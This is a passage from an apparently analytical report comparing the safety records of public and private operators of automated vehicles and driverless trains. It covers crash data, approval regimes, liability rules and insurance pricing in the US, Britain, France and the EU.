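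Tesla also counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before impact, compared with 30 seconds under federal reporting rules. If a driver takes control six seconds before impact, Tesla leaves the crash out of FSD's total. Some of the worst crashes may be missing too, because they destroy the equipment that reports them.

Tesla's tests in Europe covered too few miles to settle the question. Its engineers drove about 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. At the North American rate, that distance would produce about 0.15 major collisions of any kind, so zero was the likely result.

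Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and its supervising driver together. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen recordings of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians. Each takeover like this improves FSD's crash rate, even though the car might have hit someone without a driver. FSD with an attentive driver may be safer than manual driving, but Tesla's figures can't show whether it is, or by how much.

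Outsiders can't redo the calculation. Senators Markey and Blumenthal point out in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, and that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds the details of its crashes. They want NHTSA to collect mileage, road types and the data behind safety claims.

### Same profit motive, different incentives

Waymo and Tesla both answer to investors, but Waymo loses money when one of its driverless cars hits someone, while Tesla can often leave much of the cost with the customer. Tesla's own conduct supports the idea that who pays affects how careful a company is. Reuters reported that for its robotaxi service in Austin, Tesla mapped a limited zone, trained the software on particular streets and put monitors in the cars. Its customers can use FSD far beyond any such zone. Who pays doesn't fully explain the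 difference, since a car without a driver needs better software and Tesla also wanted a successful launch.

A company can sell driver assistance and still be careful about safety. General Motors limits its Super Cruise system to mapped roads and uses a camera to check that drivers are watching. Koopman cites the company's claim of no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, though this leaves out crashes that were someone else's fault. Mercedes-Benz went further and said it would accept responsibility while its Level 3 system was driving. In California the system worked only in daylight at up to 40 mph.

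Private ownership is therefore too broad a category to explain safety on the road. It includes both Waymo, which bears the consequences of its software's mistakes, and Tesla, which sells its software to car buyers and asks them to catch its mistakes.

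## Safety under public and private operators of the same technology

A direct test of ownership would change only who runs the technology. Driverless metros come closest to this, because a few cities run some lines themselves and hire companies to run others.

### Contractor-run metros

In Vancouver, a subsidiary of TransLink, the region's public transport authority, runs the Expo Line. ProTrans BC, part of the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis, runs the Canada Line for a private consortium that shares ownership of the line with TransLink.

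| | Canada Line | Expo Line |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | ProTrans BC, a contractor | A TransLink subsidiary |
| Opened | August 2009 | December 1985 |
| Length | 19.2 km | 36.4 km |
| Stations | 17 | 24 |
| Daily riders in 2025 | 127,600 | 321,800 |
| Trains | Two cars, conventional motors | Four to six cars, linear motors |

Both lines run without drivers at up to 80 km/h and use versions of the same control system. Neither appears to have had a collision or derailment that killed a passenger, but this is weak evidence about the safety of contractors. If a typical driverless line has one accident that injures passengers every 25 years, as the Yokohama line did up to 2019, the Canada Line would have about an even chance of reaching its present age without one. If the contractor had tripled that accident rate, the chance would still be about one in eight.

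Falls and jumps from platforms are a more frequent cause of death on lines like these, and neither line has platform doors. The Expo Line carries two and a half times as many passengers as the other line, so it should have more such deaths even if the risk to each passenger is the same. Differences between the stations would also affect the comparison.

São Paulo's Line 4 has run without drivers since 2010 under ViaQuatro, a private company with a 30-year concession from the state. Most lines run by the state's own metro company have drivers, but the company also runs Line 15, a driverless monorail. A burst tyre closed the monorail for about three months in 2020, and two of its trains collided in March 2023 before the line had opened for the day. No similar crash on Line 4 is widely known. However, the monorail runs on rubber tyres along a concrete beam, and this design may have more faults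 than a metro, whoever operates it.

In May 2025, a passenger also died on São Paulo's privately operated Line 5 after becoming trapped between a train and the platform doors. A sister company of ViaQuatro had taken over the line from the state in 2018. One death isn't enough to conclude that the state would have run the line more safely, especially as a platform door also appears to have trapped the passenger who died on Shanghai's publicly owned Line 15.

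London's Docklands Light Railway has changed operators while keeping the same track. Public bodies ran it for its first ten years, and contractors have run it since 1997. Its best-known collision in service happened at a junction in April 1991, during the public period, between a train running automatically and one under manual control. The railway was less than four years old at the time, and it replaced its original control system before the first contractor arrived. A simple comparison of the two periods would therefore credit the contractor with improvements made before it took over.

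Like the contractor that runs the Docklands line, the one that runs Copenhagen's publicly owned driverless metro is itself partly publicly owned. Its owners are the rail manufacturer Hitachi and ATM, a transport company that belongs to the city of Milan.

Public bodies ran the lines in Washington and Kuala Lumpur that had much worse accidents, but neither city has a similar contractor-run line to compare with them. Pooling lines from many cities would be of limited help. If contractor-run lines had an accident every 12.5 years and publicly run lines every 25 years, a researcher would need about 68 accidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would require nearly 570 years of service in each group, which twenty contractor-run lines would take 28 years to accumulate. Accident counts can therefore rule out a very large difference between operators, but probably not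 a doubling of the risk.

Near misses, overridden doors and late maintenance are far more common than accidents, so comparing their rates would show sooner whether safety differs between public and private operators. TransLink and São Paulo's state government could require both kinds of operator to publish records of these events in the same format.

### Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains

Rio Tinto, a mining company, runs its own railway to carry iron ore to ports in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. MQ World reports that about 50 driverless trains have run there since 2019. The trains are more than 2 km long, and some of their routes cross public roads, so the track is less separated from the public than a metro's.

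An Australian railway operator needs accreditation, which requires satisfying the national rail safety regulator that it can manage the risks. In 2012 Rio Tinto said it expected to launch driverless trains in 2014. It first ran trains in automatic mode with drivers aboard. The regulator approved driverless running in May 2018, and the first driverless delivery of ore followed in July. This private owner therefore accepted a long delay too, though, as in Nuremberg, the system may simply not have been ready.

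At least four accidents involving these trains became public between 2022 and 2024.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | The rear wagons of a loaded train derailed after it left the Gudai-Darri mine |
| June 2023 | A train derailed |
| February 2024 | An empty train derailed at the port of Dampier |
| May 2024 | A recovery train hit the broken-down driverless train it had come to fetch |

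The last accident damaged 22 wagons and three locomotives. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* reports that Rio Tinto suspended its "on-site override" procedure during the investigation. The miners' union claimed somebody had sent the override command to the wrong train. The company replied that its signalling, automation and operating procedures were safe. If the union is right, the collision closely resembles the one in Kuala Lumpur, where a state-owned company also lost track of a broken-down train during a manual recovery.

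If 50 trains each average 20 km/h over a whole year, including time spent loading and unloading, together they cover about 9 million km. Four accidents between the start of 2019 and mid-2024 would then be roughly one every 12 million km. The press may have missed smaller accidents. No public body appears to run driverless freight trains of this kind, so this rate cannot be compared with a public operator's.

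Nobody was hurt in the May 2024 collision, and MQ World writes that none of the earlier derailments caused an injury or was linked to automation. These trains carry no passengers or crew, so the lack of injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it would be on a passenger railway. A similar collision between two metro trains could have injured dozens of people.

The quality of the investigations is a greater concern. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the country's independent accident investigator, declined to examine the 2022 derailment, according to Australian Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident*. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports that the ATSB did not pursue the 2024 collision either. The rail safety regulator investigated both accidents, but it had approved the system itself.

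The bureau did investigate two ore-train collisions that involved drivers. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) reports that the driver of a train belonging to BHP, another mining company, had been waking often and sleeping with the lights on. After a 2019 collision near Weipa, in Queensland, the bureau published ten findings, and the operator and the national standards board changed their practices, according to ATSB's *Multiple safety actions taken in response to Weipa train collision* (2023). Less is publicly known about which driverless train received an override command in the 2024 collision. Other operators of driverless trains could have learned from a full report on that collision.

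### Public agencies with automated vehicles on streets

Public agencies that run automated vehicles on streets could help separate the effect of ownership from the effect of running on a track. So far, these street services are small and nearly always have an employee aboard.

In June 2025 the Jacksonville Transportation Authority in Florida opened a 3.5-mile automated downtown service. A private firm, Beep, runs it under contract, using adapted Ford vans with attendants aboard. Osaka Metro, which the city of Osaka owns, ran automated buses at the 2025 World Expo. In April one rolled into a wall at a terminal with no passengers aboard, and the company suspended automated driving while it looked for the cause. In Scotland, a private operator ran a publicly subsidised automated bus service across the Forth Road Bridge, with two staff on each bus. The service ended in February 2025 because too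 few people used it.

No agency appears to have published a crash rate that outsiders could compare with Waymo's, and most fleets are too small to produce a meaningful one. Ten shuttles that each cover 50 miles a day for 300 days a year would travel 150,000 miles. Human drivers would have about 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. An agency with such a fleet would need more than five years without an injury crash to show that its shuttles were safer than human drivers. Even then, the attendants and the shuttles' low speed would explain part of the difference.

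A better comparison may come from Switzerland. In October 2025 PostBus, a subsidiary of the state-owned Swiss Post, announced that it would test Baidu's cars in the east of the country and open a public service by early 2027. A public operator would then be using much the same cars and software as Baidu itself uses in China. Swiss roads are very different from Wuhan's, so crash rates alone wouldn't show which operator was safer. A more informative sign would be whether PostBus holds back software updates that Baidu has already released in China, or keeps staff aboard for longer.

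### Public facilities and environmental law

Other industries have far more data on public and private operators that do the same job. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) examined whether public bodies obey US environmental law as well as companies do. They used Environmental Protection Agency records. The Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and the Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and nearly 90% of the utilities.

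The statistical model compared public and private facilities, controlling for the state, the year, the facility's earlier violations, and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county. It also controlled for features such as a utility's size and whether it used groundwater.

| Measure | Average | Extra at public facilities | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities breaking air rules in a year | 11% | 1 percentage point | 9% |
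| Facilities with high-priority air violations | 5% | 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 0.02 | 14% |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 0.18 | 29% |

The differences are small in absolute terms. The model predicts about two more health violations a year among 100 public water utilities than among 100 similar private ones. The gap is wider for monitoring violations, such as taking too few samples or reporting results late. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better sign of how well a utility is managed, because polluted source water can cause a health violation under any owner.

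One explanation for the gap between public and private operators is that public managers have more trouble paying for compliance. A company can usually pass the cost on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. A public body also has less to fear from the regulator, because a fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and nobody can close a city's only water supply.

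The evidence that public operators are punished less is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke air pollution rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. They were also slightly less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement, but chance could explain both of those differences.

The results may not hold broadly. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still looked worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water utilities by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its detailed results as broadly consistent with their own. Ownership also isn't random, since a city may end up with the water system or hospital that no company wanted, and adjusting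 for county averages can only partly correct for that.

For automation, the study is most useful as a warning about regulators, who would probably find a city-run robotaxi service as hard to suspend as Washington's Metrorail or a dominant private fleet. The study can't show that public operators have more accidents, because a late water sample is very different from a collision.

Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) suggests stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as possible remedies besides privatisation.

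### Nuclear plants after their sale

The sale of American nuclear plants is a closer comparison for automation because the same machines kept running under new owners. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested whether the new owners neglected safety.

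Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. This controls for improvements that all reactors shared, such as better training, and for lasting differences between the two groups. The measures, which Hausman (2014) describes in an article for the London School of Economics, were fires, unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them fell at the reactors that were sold, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

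The reactors also ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because shutdowns became shorter. Hausman suggests that the two results have the same cause. A 2,000-megawatt plant that sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour loses $120,000 in revenue for every hour it is shut down, or about $20 million a week. An owner that bears this loss has a stronger reason to prevent the malfunctions that lead to shutdowns than a utility whose regulator lets it charge customers for its costs.

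By the same figures, the owner also has a reason to keep running a plant with a known fault. Postponing a week-long repair saves $20 million for now, and the owner keeps that saving if the fault never becomes serious. The incentive to repair depends on the threat of forced closure, and Hausman stresses that the result relies on a strong regulator with the power to shut down unsafe plants and might not hold under weaker rules. Hausman also warns that an owner might skip repairs at a plant close to retirement, because it has few future profits to protect. A robotaxi company running out of money would be in a similar position.

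Later work weakened the finding. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller improvement in emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The two sides disagree about whether the sales made the reactors safer, but neither found that the reactors became more dangerous by these measures.

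Many of the sellers were private companies with regulated prices, and the reactors that stayed with utilities had a mixture of private and government owners, so the sales were not a switch from public to private ownership. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, points out that "public utility" refers to the service a utility provides, not to public ownership. The sales mainly changed who gained when a reactor ran well. The buyers also built up fleets, and three companies came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity, so experience with many reactors may explain part of the improvement.

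Benson extended the work on reliability to nearly all the world's reactors and found large gains from market reforms in the United States and Canada but modest gains or none elsewhere. One Canadian case resembles a metro contract, since a private company leases and runs the eight reactors at the Bruce plant in Ontario. Benson grouped them with the reactors that independent companies own, because one site is not enough to measure the effect of leasing alone.

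None of these studies can measure the risk of a meltdown, which is the accident people most want to prevent. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer fires and malfunctions are also less likely to have a catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable for accidents with ordinary causes, but less so for a rare fault that gives no warning.

### British railways before and after privatisation

Private companies began replacing British Rail, the state railway, in 1994. One company, Railtrack, owned the tracks and signals, and others ran the trains. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) asked whether accidents became more common than they would have been under British Rail.

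Nobody can observe that alternative, so Evans extended British Rail's trend. Its rate of fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre had fallen by 5.0% a year since 1967, and other kinds of accident had also become rarer. The "expected" figures in the table assume that these improvements would have continued until 2003. They come from Evans's summary in the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010).

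| Accidents after privatisation | Actual | Expected | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains | 209 | 319 | −110 | 26 |
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 9 | 10.8 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 28 | 43.5 | −15.5 | 11.4 |
| Other significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 915 | 1,146 | −231 | 55 |

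All four kinds of accident were less frequent than expected. The differences in the first and last rows are unlikely to be chance, because each is at least about twice its standard error. The difference in the second row, which covers the accidents people feared most, is much less certain. Its margin of error includes both about a dozen fewer fatal accidents than British Rail would have had and about eight more.

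These train accidents killed 59 people, compared with an expected 39.6. The excess is due to the collision at Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, which killed 31 people after a train passed a red signal. Most fatal train accidents kill only a few people, so one very severe accident can account for a large share of a decade's deaths, and Evans found that this excess could also be due to chance.

The journalist Christian Wolmar makes the best-known case against privatisation by examining particular accidents. At Hatfield in 2000, a cracked rail broke under a train and four people died. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor had known about the cracks but had not replaced the rail. Wolmar argues that the accidents at Hatfield and Ladbroke Grove would not have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but replies that British Rail might have had other accidents instead,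 which nobody can examine in detail because they didn't happen. Both can be right, because splitting the railway into separate companies may have created new dangers, as divided responsibility did among the companies behind Yokohama's trains, while other changes reduced the overall danger.

One such change was a new system that automatically brakes trains at signals. Up to the end of the 1990s, trains that passed red signals caused about four fatal accidents a decade in Britain. Between Ladbroke Grove and the OECD report they caused none, which Evans attributes to the braking system and not to privatisation. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports that by the end of 2019 the main line had gone twelve calendar years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. A derailment at Carmont in Scotland killed three people in August 2020. Those twelve years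 provide little evidence for private ownership of the track, because Network Rail, a not-for-profit company that the government later classed as a public body, had replaced Railtrack in 2002.

Evans applied the same method to Japan, which split up and began to privatise its national railway in 1987. Train accidents had been falling by 5.0% a year, and afterwards they were slightly rarer than the trend predicted, though not significantly so. Excluding bullet trains, whose growing share of traffic made the later figures look better, did not change the conclusion. But the method counts accidents regardless of severity, so the 2005 derailment of a commuter train at Amagasaki, which killed 107 people, counts as a single accident. The driver was running late and took a curve too fast, and the operator, JR West, had a practice of punishing drivers for delays.

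In *The economics of railway safety*, Evans (2013) reviewed the evidence from Britain, Japan and the United States and found no sign that restructuring had made railways less safe. The American railways were private before and after the reforms, so only Britain and Japan provide evidence on the effect of changing ownership. The wider evidence is also limited. The OECD report describes a review by Egan and colleagues of studies on privatisation and health or safety in any industry. Of 13,532 potentially relevant studies, only 11 met the review's standards, and Egan and colleagues found no robust evidence that privatisation had increased injuries to workers or customers.

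These results count against the idea that private operators inevitably cut corners, but governments also increased inspection when they changed the owners. Britain's Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff in the 1980s, 70 at privatisation in 1994 and 200 by 2006. The OECD report describes similar increases for buses in Britain and for trucks, airlines and railways in the United States. Evans's figures therefore measure private operation under closer supervision, and they can't predict the accident record of a country that privatises its railways without hiring more inspectors.

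## Proof of safety before service and payment after accidents

Britain hired more railway inspectors when it privatised its trains, so rules may explain an operator's caution better than ownership does. Railway operators generally have to prove that a driverless line is safe before it opens. American robotaxi companies can start with much less proof, but they risk recalls, lawsuits and losing their permits if something goes wrong.

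Four of the cases already described allow a rough test.

| | Needed approval first | Had weak outside supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Public operator | Nuremberg's metro opened late, after long testing | Washington's Metrorail neglected a known kind of fault, and nine people died |
| Private operator | Rio Tinto ran its automatic trains with drivers aboard until the regulator approved driverless running | Uber removed safeguards from its test cars in Arizona, and a pedestrian died |

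Operators under similar rules behaved more alike than operators with similar owners. But four cases picked with hindsight are weak evidence, and other cases fit this pattern less well. The prefectural governor had approved the design of Yokohama's trains, yet it was dangerous. Waymo launches in stages even in Arizona, where the law requires little.

Unlike metro operators, whose tunnels are fixed in place, companies testing self-driving cars can also move to a state with looser rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 cars that Uber was testing in San Francisco without a permit, and Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which didn't require one.

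### How a driverless metro gets permission to open

Approval starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list dangerous situations, such as two trains on the same stretch of track or a door opening between stations, and estimate how likely and harmful each is. They set the highest acceptable frequency for each, called the tolerable hazard rate, and work out how reliable the preventive equipment must be to meet it.

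European standards sort safety functions into four safety-integrity levels. At the highest level, which usually covers keeping trains apart, a function may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ times an hour. The higher rate is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous running.

A line with 50 trains, each running 20 hours a day, accumulates 365,000 train-hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, one function would fail dangerously somewhere on the line about every 270 years. If the world's roughly 14,000 automated metro carriages ran as four-car trains for the same hours, such a failure would happen about every four years. Not every dangerous failure causes an accident, but even the strictest level doesn't rule accidents out.

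Nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing. It would take about 300 million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸, and the 50 trains would need more than 800 years. Engineers therefore rely on calculation. Suppose two computers must agree before a train moves, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and staff find and repair any fault within ten hours. The rate at which both are faulty together is:

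2 × 10⁻⁵ × (10⁻⁵ × 10) = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The first term is the rate at which either computer fails, and the bracket is the chance that the other fails before the repair. The result holds only if the two failures are independent. In Kuala Lumpur, a train's second control computer broke down less than two hours after the first, which should be very rare if the faults were unconnected. Software mistakes don't happen at random, so the standards mostly prescribe how to write and check software.

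Britain's guidance for trains without staff, the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), refers operators to these standards but sets no failure rate of its own. The automated system as a whole must be at least as safe as one with human drivers and signallers. Some of the guidance's conditions would have helped in accidents abroad. A train must detect its own derailment, brake and alert the controllers. In Tokyo, controllers had the power restored to a train without knowing it had derailed. Nobody may reset the controls to let a train leave while something obstructs a door, as someone reportedly did in Shanghai. Trains must also detect obstacles ahead where this is necessary and reasonably practicable. The Office of Rail and Road's 2022 draft of the *Principles* proposed sending an empty train along the whole line before each day's service.

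In France, a new or altered system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in use, a principle known as GAME ("globalement au moins équivalent"). One risk may therefore rise if others fall by more. For example, a train line could still pass if removing drivers added one injury a decade at platform edges but prevented three in collisions.

The operator of a French metro submits safety files at several stages, from the early design to the finished line. An approved independent body assesses them, and the prefect, the state's local representative, authorises the opening with advice from a national technical service. The trial running described earlier comes near the end, when the assessors can compare the working line with the design they have reviewed. The applicant usually pays the assessor, which is a possible weakness, but the state makes the final decision.

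### Self-certification and recall on American roads

NHTSA's vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how well software drives. Smith and Wansley explain that a company can add its driving system to a car that already meets the standards and certify the result itself.

Federal law can therefore be stricter about a missing brake pedal than about untested software. Companies with unconventional vehicles may need an exemption, and Amazon's Zoox obtained one for its robotaxi. According to the technology writer Bode, NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no traditional controls, on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.

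Once cars are in service, NHTSA depends on crash reports. Its original 2021 order gave companies one day to report serious crashes and required monthly reports of the rest. If the reports suggest a defect, the agency opens an investigation, exchanges data with the company and negotiates a remedy, and the company usually declares a recall. This process starts only after a fault has appeared on public roads.

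States can add their own requirements. In Arizona, a company gives the state a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that its cars meet federal standards and can obey traffic law. The state can suspend a dangerous car's registration but doesn't set its own standards for the software. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and its Department of Motor Vehicles can refuse the next permit if a company's record is poor. Under the rules Smith and Wansley describe, which California has since been updating, companies testing cars had to report their mileage and crashes but those with deployment permits did not, so the state received less information as the fleets grew.

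Permits also give California a faster remedy than a recall. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars because they drove into construction zones, and had temporarily stopped using freeways. After the cars returned to freeways, three entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV said the company's corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and that it had also restricted freeway driving in other markets while it evaluated its performance.

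The ban is good evidence that a rule can make a private company more careful. It was also narrow, since Waymo could keep driving on city streets, where its safety record is strongest.

### American law in December 2026

Congress still hasn't passed a law on automated cars. The main proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

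A wider car-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, passed the full committee 48 to 1, according to Congress Docket. Consumer Reports describes it as the car-safety part of a larger transport bill that Congress renews about every five years. Another committee has passed its own part, which includes rules for driverless trucks. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that that part was still not law in mid-November. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the committee once Democrats take over the House, has said he won't start from scratch. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, though legislators can reintroduce it.

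NHTSA is also preparing the first federal requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests for them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. In September, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* again promised competency standards. Clear tests are easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, but a railway safety case also requires the applicant to search for hazards that no one has listed.

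California has opened its roads to more driverless vehicles this year and added penalties for their operators. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that companies can now seek permits for driverless heavy trucks, a change the Teamsters union is challenging in court. A new rule penalises robotaxi companies whose cars block emergency services for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). On 12 November, by contrast, a council committee in Washington, D.C., voted down a bill to allow driverless taxis (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

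The dispute over state laws matters most for safety. Companies argue that they need one clear set of rules to expand across the country. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, told Congress that some of the proposals before it would weaken federal powers and remove state and local consumer laws. NHTSA does not yet have good tests ready. A single national standard would be reasonable if it did, but a law that overrode the states before then could remove powers like the one California used in November and leave nothing in their place.

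### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone may use it that way, much as railways need approval in advance. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a service with no driver aboard also needs a licensed operator. The safety principles behind authorisation decisions must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver.

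| System | Before service | If problems appear |
|---|---|---|
| French driverless metro | Independent assessment, then state authorisation | The state can restrict or stop the service |
| Robotaxi in Arizona | Written statement and police plan | The state can suspend registrations |
| Robotaxi in California | Permits for each stage, based partly on the testing record | The DMV can restrict or suspend permits |
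| Self-driving car under the British Act | Authorisation of the vehicle and, if it has no driver, a licence for the operator | The government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

Under the Act, withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. By contrast, Cruise's penalties for misleading American authorities were tiny compared with its budget. The Act also bans companies from marketing driver assistance in a way that suggests the car can drive itself. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates victims first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer, so an injured person doesn't have to prove a software defect.

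Britain has no safety record yet to compare with California's, so it is too early to tell whether this approach works. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### How damages affect precautions

Making companies pay for accidents can prevent accidents if the companies expect to pay enough. Suppose a robotaxi company has a 2% chance each year of a software failure that would cause $500 million of harm, and a precaution costing $3 million a year would reduce the chance to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year (1% of $500 million). But an operator that cares only about its own costs will decide based on how much of that harm it would have to pay for.

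| Operator | Most it would pay | Expected saving per year | Takes the $3 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that can pay in full | $500 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Company with $200 million and no insurance | $200 million | $2 million | No |
| Company liable for a third of the harm | $167 million | $1.7 million | No |
| Operator with damages capped at $1 million | $1 million | $10,000 | No |

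Economists call the second case the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Compulsory insurance helps, but California only requires companies to show they could pay a $5 million judgment, 1% of the harm in this example. The third case resembles *Benavides v. Tesla* before the jury added punitive damages.

The table applies when the operator must pay for an accident even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, the operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The company with $200 million would then take the precaution, because that would cost $3 million and end its liability, while skipping it would leave an expected bill of $4 million a year (2% of $200 million). But victims would have to prove that the company should have taken the precaution, which is hard when only the company understands its software.

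### Damages against public bodies

Many American states cap damages against public bodies, often at a few hundred thousand dollars per person, and give some official decisions full immunity. A city-run robotaxi service could therefore be in the last row of the table. The caps protect public budgets, but they leave victims with part of the cost and weaken the financial incentive to prevent accidents.

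Private operators sometimes benefit from caps on damages too. In 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A public agency, Metrolink, ran the service through a private contractor, whose driver had been sending text messages. Federal law limited the damages from one passenger-rail accident to $200 million, whether the operator was public or private. The judge who divided the money concluded that the victims' losses exceeded the limit by more than $100 million.

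Even without a cap, taxpayers would pay the damages. Public managers have to find $3 million for a precaution in this year's budget, while the damages from any lawsuit might come years later and out of another budget. Company managers can be short-sighted too, but shareholders lose money when a company pays damages, and they have some power to replace the managers. Voters can remove a mayor, but they usually do so only after a serious accident.

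Liability and fines are therefore weaker checks on public operators, which makes approval before service and an independent regulator more important for them. Criminal charges and dismissal affect officials personally, but they can encourage people to hide mistakes, as Metrorail's habit of blaming individuals probably did.

### How insurers price robotaxis

Insurers could charge companies today for the risk of future damages. To do this they have to predict claims, but robotaxis produce few. Swiss Re's comparison relied on only 11 claims against Waymo.

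When data is scarce, insurers usually combine a customer's own record with a wider average:

Estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

In credibility-weighted pricing, Z is the weight given to the customer's own record. It ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with experience. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. The data includes very minor crashes, so the crash rates are much higher than insurance claim rates.

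| City | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The method prevents an insurer from overreacting to a few crashes, but it also reduces the reward for safety. If Waymo halved its crash rate in Austin and the average stayed the same, the combined estimate for the city would fall by only about 10%. Waymo would save little on a premium based on that estimate until it had driven many more miles.

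Crash rates are even harder to predict for new cities. Jang proposes giving the most weight to data from cities with similar streets where robotaxis already operate, so Boston's estimate relies on San Francisco's record. The predicted range is 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles for Boston and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. Both central estimates are also around a fifth or less of the average in the four existing cities, so an insurer would be unwise to base a premium on them. Jang calculates that robotaxis would need to operate in about twelve cities before a single test could reliably show that matching cities by their streets improves the predictions.

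A software update can also change a fleet's risk overnight and make its past claims a poor guide to future ones. The largest companies may insure themselves, as Smith and Wansley point out, in which case no outside insurer would examine them. Insurance can make sure victims receive money, but it can't yet replace a regulator's judgement of whether a new service is safe.

### The European Union's new liability rules

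The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they weren't negligent. The new version explicitly covers software, including AI. A company can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update or fails to fix with a security update.

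The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove a defect. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. These rules would matter in a case like *Benavides*, where the victims' expert had to recover crash data that Tesla had denied having.

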